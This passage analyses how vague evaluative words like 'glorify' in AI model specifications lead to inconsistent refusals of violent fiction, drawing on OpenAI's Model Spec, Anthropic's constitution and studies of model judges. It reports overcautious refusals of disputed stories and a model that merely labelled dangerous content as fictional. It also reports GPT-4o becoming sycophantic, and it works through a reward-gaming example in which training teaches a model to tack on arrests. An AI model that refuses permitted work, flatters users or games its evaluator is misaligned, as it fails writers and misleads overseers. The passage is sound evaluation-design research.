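Telling the AI that a scene is fictional isn't reliable evidence that the request is harmless, although it is a natural way to avoid such errors. In one of Oesterling and colleagues' tests, a language model told to make unsafe replies safe sometimes left the dangerous content unchanged and only added a note saying that the description was fictional.

Tests of wrongful refusal usually rely on requests that nearly everyone considers harmless, so they can detect the absurd refusals above but leave out the disputed stories. A system could get a perfect score on such a test and still refuse all 200 disputed stories in the worked example. A better test would include stories with a known level of disagreement and report the refusal rate at each level. For stories that half of readers object to, a refusal rate of 5% or 95% would show users which half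 the system's decisions usually match.

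## Writing model specifications with words such as "glorify"

A model specification has to state its standard for glorification in words, whereas a refusal classifier learns from labels. The developer may then use those words to train and test the model and to explain its behaviour to the public. If the specification says "do not glorify violence", someone still has to decide whether each story does so, and that may not be the person who wrote the rule.

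### OpenAI's rules on violent and hateful content

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has several rules that could apply to a violent story. They depend on terms similar to "glorify", but don't use the word itself.

| Subject | Evaluative words | What can make the content acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Violent extremism | "praises, endorses, or aids" | A critical, discouraging or factual discussion, for example in news or education |
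| Hatred of protected groups | "endorse or legitimize" | An objective point of view in a critical, analytical or educational context |
| Gore and erotica | "extreme" (for gore) | A scientific, historical, news, artistic or other appropriate context |
| Illegal behaviour | "encouraging or promoting" | Neutral facts about the behaviour and its consequences |
| Abuse of individuals | "gratuitous" | An explicit instruction from the user |

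"Gratuitous" matters least, because users can override the rule that uses it. In one approved reply, the model roasts a short, balding professor who asked to be roasted. Users can't override the other four rules, so a novelist who disagrees with the model about whether her chapter endorses extremism can't just tell it to go ahead.

Only the rule on gore and erotica mentions art, and one of its examples limits the exception for artistic work. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the assistant in the approved reply declines to be explicit and writes a milder version. A short story is presumably artistic, so the exception must require more than a request for fiction, but the rule doesn't specify what. It also has no example for gore and doesn't define how much gore is "extreme".

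The rule on hatred is harder to apply to fiction. A novel narrated by a bigot has no objective point of view, even if every chapter makes him look ridiculous. A literal reader would say it fails the test, while a reader who applies Booth's idea of the unreliable narrator would say the novel as a whole is critical.

The examples for extremism are clearer, but they cover easier cases. The model must not write a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS, even with a disclaimer. It may quote an antisemitic slogan if it labels the slogan as propaganda and explains the harm. The attitude toward extremism is obvious in both cases. None of the examples covers a novelist who wants a charming recruiter to give a persuasive speech in a book that later exposes him.

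OpenAI also tells the model to normally assume good intentions and help when it can't tell whether a user means to do something illegal and no other rule forbids the request. The model should never ask about the user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. So it can ask a crime writer questions to improve her scene, but it can't question her intentions before agreeing to write it.

OpenAI has since revised the document. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 and safeguards that make the model more careful with graphic content and romantic or sexualised role-play. The same story can therefore be acceptable for an adult but not for a teenager, whether it glorifies or criticises harm.

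### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), it moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles but keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the change partly because Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to situations they didn't mention.

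The two companies also write for different readers. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the 84-page constitution names Claude as its main audience and explains to it the reasons behind its values. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec is mainly for people, including users, researchers and policymakers.

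If a developer explains to a model why stories that celebrate murder are a concern, the model may handle an unfamiliar story sensibly even without a definition of "celebrate". But a novelist who reads the same explanation still can't predict whether the model will write her next chapter.

### How far model judges agree about a specification

Developers and researchers often use language models as judges to check whether responses follow a specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently such judges apply OpenAI's specification. They generated hundreds of thousands of requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice. They then gave three judges the complete specification, a request and an OpenAI model's response,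 and asked whether the response complied.

The judges assessed 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses, and κ for all three was 0.42. Rare labels can't explain the low κ, because the judges flagged about 40% of responses on average. At that rate, pairs would agree on about 52% of responses by chance, and they agreed on only about 72% on average.

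Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification rather than oversights. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen Z slang and emojis, and the model declined out of respect for the subject. Gemini approved the refusal because the specification allows a model to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Claude objected because the specification also allows users to have their own text transformed. Both judges had a relevant passage to cite, and the specification doesn't establish which takes priority.

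Here too, the failure rate depends heavily on how many judges must object. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed on 9.7% if a majority of judges had to flag each response, and on 49.4% if one judge was enough.

These results probably overstate disagreement about everyday requests, because the researchers designed theirs to be difficult. The judges are also well behind current models. But one of the requests is close to what a rule on glorification would have to deal with. It is for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift gadgets, in which the theft should seem "exciting and cool" and there should be no moral lesson. One reader of OpenAI's rules could say that such a story promotes illegal behaviour, while another could say that the ban is about encouraging the user to steal, not about what fictional teenagers do.

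Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, audited 16 models against published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also using language models as judges. They found it easy to evaluate a rule that refusals should usually be one sentence long and never preachy. The method worked badly for a rule about imminent danger, which requires the model to try to prevent harm but also to give only generic advice and admit that it lacks expertise. The judges followed the rule's wording rather than its purpose and marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which might have saved someone's life.

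The main score in *SpecEval* is the percentage of answers from a developer's model that follow the developer's rules, as judged by the developer's own model. It was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. A high score doesn't show that the model applies a rule as its authors meant it. If a model classified every charming criminal as glorifying crime, it would avoid writing such characters and then rate its own stories as compliant.

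### Negations and exceptions

The rule "Do not glorify violence, unless the work is satire" contains a negation and an exception as well as the vague word "glorify". In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether such phrasing affects model judges. They wrote 12 criteria for how a helper should behave in a support conversation and phrased each in four ways, in Korean and in English. Six inexpensive models then applied the criteria to 60 translated real conversations and 144 short ones written to test borderline cases.

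The table shows the average agreement (κ) between models from different companies when the criteria were in English and the conversations in Korean. The second column gives an invented equivalent for fiction.

| Phrasing | Equivalent for fiction | Real conversations | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The story presents the killing critically. | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Negated | The story does not present the killing uncritically. | 0.68 | 0.78 |
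| Conditional | If the killing is unjustified, the story presents it critically. | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| With an exception | The story presents the killing critically. This does not apply if the killing is justified. | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The first two phrasings mean the same thing, as do the last two, but a model gave different verdicts on a matching pair in 11–15% of cases. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified that a counsellor had summarised the conversation, but marked the counsellor as violating a Korean criterion against finishing without a summary. Across both languages, the odds that two judges disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the other three phrasings as for affirmative ones, although the table shows a small gap for real conversations and English criteria.

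Stronger models may largely avoid this problem. In the borderline cases, Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran for comparison, always gave the same verdict whether the English criteria were affirmative or negated. It was also the only model that reasoned at length, so the study can't show whether its size or its reasoning explains this consistency.

In 36 of the borderline cases, the client only hinted at the situation that would trigger the exception. Judges took the client's words literally in 43% to 92% of verdicts, depending on the model and the language. This finding is more worrying for satire than the first, because deadpan satire also leaves readers to infer its disapproval. Two judges could therefore apply the same exception for satire to quite different sets of stories.

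None of these three studies examines fiction separately or addresses whether a story glorifies harm. Han and Kim also used no human labels, so they can show that judges are inconsistent but not which judges are right.

### From a word to a model's behaviour

A vague word can pass through several stages before it affects a story:

1. The authors of the specification write "do not glorify violence".
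2. Someone turns the rule into instructions for a judge.
3. The judge scores the drafts that a model writes, and training rewards the model for high scores.
4. The model learns which features of a draft raise its score and applies them to new requests.

Azar reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses. While the *SpecEval* researchers were developing their test questions, they used a judge to score trial answers, and it first wrote its own refinement of each rule. If a developer trained a model with a judge that did this, the judge's version of "glorify" would matter more than the published one, and few people would read it.

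Training can also turn a judge's uncertainty into a firm habit. Suppose a crime story earns 8 points for quality if the killer escapes and 7 if the police arrest him in a clumsy last paragraph. The judge says that 40% of the stories with an escape glorify violence, and 10% of those with an arrest. If each such verdict costs 5 points, the average scores are:

- **Escape:** 8 − 0.4 × 5 = 6.0
- **Arrest:** 7 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.5

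The model scores higher when it adds the arrest, so training pushes it to do so nearly every time, even though the judge did not object to 60% of the escapes. If the penalty for each objection were 3 points instead of 5, the escape would score 6.8 and the arrest 6.7, and training would favour the escape, which is the better story. The choice flips at a penalty of about 3.3 points, a number nobody could learn from the specification. With the 5-point penalty, users wouldn't see a refusal, only crime stories that nearly always end in an arrest.

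Real training is much messier than this, but the weights clearly matter. Ahmed and colleagues recount that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, even though OpenAI's published specification had a rule against flattery. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals.

Adding a statement of values to a model's instructions isn't a reliable remedy. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to rank 16 values. It then put each model's own ranking in its prompt and tested whether the model's choices in moral dilemmas matched the ranking better. The effect was inconsistent, and many models' choices matched their rankings less well than before.

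Mahajan and colleagues also summarise research by Buyl and colleagues (2025) on discretion in AI alignment. When principles conflict or give too little guidance, annotators and training algorithms have a lot of freedom in ranking a model's answers. In the example, the meaning of "glorify" depends on who wrote the judge's instructions, how the judge interprets stories and who set the penalty. Each of these may have had more influence than the people who wrote the specification.

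Some of this discretion could be deliberate but hidden from the public. OpenAI says that its public specification leaves out some internal policy distinctions. A developer could have a careful definition of "endorse" that its staff and judges use, but a writer whose story the model refused couldn't look it up.

### Four ways to rewrite one rule

The authors of a specification can try to reduce this discretion by rewriting the rule. Take an invented story with a proud killer as its narrator:

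> I have killed forty-one people and I have never been late. Clients rate me 4.9 out of 5. I lost the tenth of a star over a carpet. Last week a man asked why this was happening to him, so I gave him the customer service number. His daughter rang it all night, and by morning we had made her a priority caller. We are hiring, by the way, and you have steady hands.

The story continues in this voice until the company names him employee of the year. It is a satire of businesses that measure everything about their work except whether anyone should be doing it. Here are four possible replacements for "do not glorify violence":

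| Approach | Rule |
|---|---|
| Checklist | Do not write a story with three or more of these features: the killer is likeable or funny; he profits from killing; nobody punishes or condemns him; the story does not show his victims' pain. |
| Contrasting examples | Do not glorify violence. Not allowed: a gunman murders a crowd, and the narrator calls him a hero for others to follow. Allowed: a gunman boasts of his murders, and a victim's mother answers him in the last chapter. |
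| Purpose and costs | Avoid stories that would make readers admire or welcome real violence. Refusing a harmless story obstructs a writer's work. Writing a harmful one could give violent people something to share. For adult users, treat a wrongful refusal as twice as bad. |
| Real-world effect | Do not write a story that gives usable instructions for killing, praises a real killer or violent group, or urges readers to commit violence. |

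**The checklist** bans the satire because the story has at least three of the listed features: the killer is funny, his employer rewards him and nobody punishes him. The television coders' checklist misclassified the sheriff film in much the same way.

The same checklist allows a solemn story in which a gentle young man murders civilians for a cause, the police shoot him dead, and the narrator calls him a saint. The story plainly glorifies the murders, but it has only two of the features. The man is likeable and his victims' pain is missing, but he gains nothing and the police punish him. The developer could catch the story by lowering the limit to two features, but would then also ban many comic crime novels.

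The satire falls between the contrasting examples. Nobody answers the killer's boasts, but he isn't presented as a hero for others to follow. One judge might reject the story because nobody answers him, while another might accept it because the desperate phone calls serve the same purpose as the mother.

The developer could add this satire to the allowed examples. That would settle how to classify this story and perhaps others like it, but a model might also start allowing propaganda because it contains jokes. More examples may also help less than the developer hopes. In Han and Kim's borderline cases, giving judges one satisfying and one violating example raised agreement on negated English criteria from 0.78 to 0.85.

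**The purpose and the weights given to each kind of mistake** help a judge decide when in doubt. Under the cut-off formula from the previous section, these weights mean that the model should refuse only when it is more than two-thirds sure that the story would do what the rule is meant to prevent. A judge who puts the chance at 50% would therefore let the model write the satire.

But a judge who misses the joke might put the chance at 80% and refuse. Stating how bad each mistake is helps a judge who is unsure, but it doesn't correct a confident misreading. The rule also means writing some stories that the judge thinks will probably make readers admire violence, which the developer might find hard to defend in public. The rule's advantage is that critics can see the trade-off and argue that "twice as bad" is the wrong number.

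**The rule about real-world effect** seems to allow the satire, since the killer is invented and the story contains no instructions. However, the last line invites the reader to apply for a job as a murderer, and a judge who reads it literally could say that it urges readers to commit violence. Changing the rule to "sincerely urges" would protect the satire, but judges would again have to work out what the story means.

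Even if every judge understood the joke, this rule would allow a novel that sincerely presents an invented killer's life as the best a man can have. A developer that cares only about instructions, recruitment and praise for real murderers may accept this. For a developer that wanted to stop its model glorifying violence, the rule covers only part of that aim. The rule also still relies on evaluative language, because judges can disagree about whether a story "praises" a real killer.

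### The case for evaluative words

The satire and the saintly murderer show why a developer might keep a word like "glorify". A checklist covers the stories its writers thought of. If McDowell's argument about thick concepts, from the theory section, is right, the checklist will make mistakes on new stories, and a judge who understands the word could notice those mistakes.

AI also produces forms of fiction that a checklist may not cover. In a role-play, for instance, the user might play the killer and make up the plot one message at a time. Nobody can say whether the killer goes unpunished, because the story has no ending yet. A model that applies the rule according to its purpose can still detect when the user has stopped telling a story and started asking it to praise a real massacre.

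This case gets stronger as models improve. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its rules exist only because earlier models couldn't work out the right behaviour from general principles. For example, it once told models to show their work on difficult calculations before answering, which they now learn to do in training. It also doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

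### The case against leaving it to the model

OpenAI nevertheless argues for detailed written rules. Intelligence can replace rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between competing values. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate about what a model should refuse.

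A writer can't predict or challenge a model's verdict that her fiction glorifies violence. A new version of the model might refuse to help with a chapter that the old one helped with, even though the specification hasn't changed. If she asks why, the answer "it glorifies violence" repeats the verdict without giving a reason for it.

Courts also apply vague words. The judges in Paris applied "offences to public morals", but they had to hear both sides and publish their reasons. OpenAI compares its specification to a constitution together with the case law that interprets it. A developer that wanted to keep "glorify" could publish its decisions on difficult stories as case law, with reasons, so that writers and judges could apply them to similar stories.

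How far to trust a model's judgment, like an expert reader's, should depend on why readers disagree. A capable model may detect irony that a hurried annotator would miss, but its intelligence gives it no special authority on whether an assassin deserves admiration. The developer should decide that openly.

Evaluative words such as "glorify" do the most harm in rules that users can't override, because one doubtful interpretation then applies to every writer. A developer could make its fixed limit something close to the real-world effect rule, and make "avoid glorifying violence" a default that adult users can switch off. A novelist who switched it off could get her satire even if the model wrongly classified it as glorification. People who think a company shouldn't produce admiring stories about murder for anyone would still object, but to the policy rather than its wording.

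### Testing a draft rule before adopting it

OpenAI's standard for a good rule is that one reader should be able to answer a realistic request in a way that another reader recognises as "clearly inside or outside the lines", apart from some judgment calls at the margins. An agreement study measures nearly the same thing, so a developer can use one to check a draft rule before training a model on it.

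For a rule about violent fiction, a developer could collect 200 stories. Half would be a random sample of the violent stories that users request, used with the users' permission. The other half would be difficult cases, such as satires, unrepentant narrators and sympathetic killers. Ten people who had no part in writing the rule would apply it to each story separately. Another ten, who had not seen the rule, would say whether they think the model should write each story. That makes 4,000 judgments, a small expense for a rule that may affect millions of conversations.

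The developer should decide in advance how many of the ten readers must give the same verdict for a story to count as clear. Eight is a better threshold than nine. When 90% of all readers would agree about a story, a random group of ten gives at least nine matching verdicts only 74% of the time, so a threshold of nine would wrongly fail about a quarter of such stories. A threshold of eight would pass 93% of them, and would pass a story that divides readers evenly only 11% of the time.

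Results for the random sample and the difficult cases should be reported separately. A rule could be clear for 95% of ordinary requests but only 40% of satires, and a combined figure of about 68% would not describe either group accurately.

High agreement isn't enough reason to adopt a rule. Readers would probably agree more on how to apply "do not write about violence" than on how to apply any of the four rewrites, but that rule would ban most crime novels. The second group of readers guards against this by showing how many of the stories a rule forbids are ones that most people think the model should write.

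Stories that divide readers show where the draft needs work. If readers explain their verdicts, the developer can see whether a clearer definition would help. The developer should test the revised draft on new stories, because it may fit only the first 200. If readers still disagree about some kind of story, the developer can choose an answer and publish it as an example, or leave the verdict to the model and say which mistake it would rather the model made.

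Model judges can reduce the work of finding difficult stories. Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreement between judges to find the parts of a specification that need a sharper definition or another example. People should still read some of the stories on which the models agree, in case the models make the same mistake.

The developer should repeat the test on the trained model, using new requests of the same kinds. Counting refusals would miss changes that training makes to the stories. If killers get caught much more often after training, the model may have learned to avoid unhappy endings instead of glorification.
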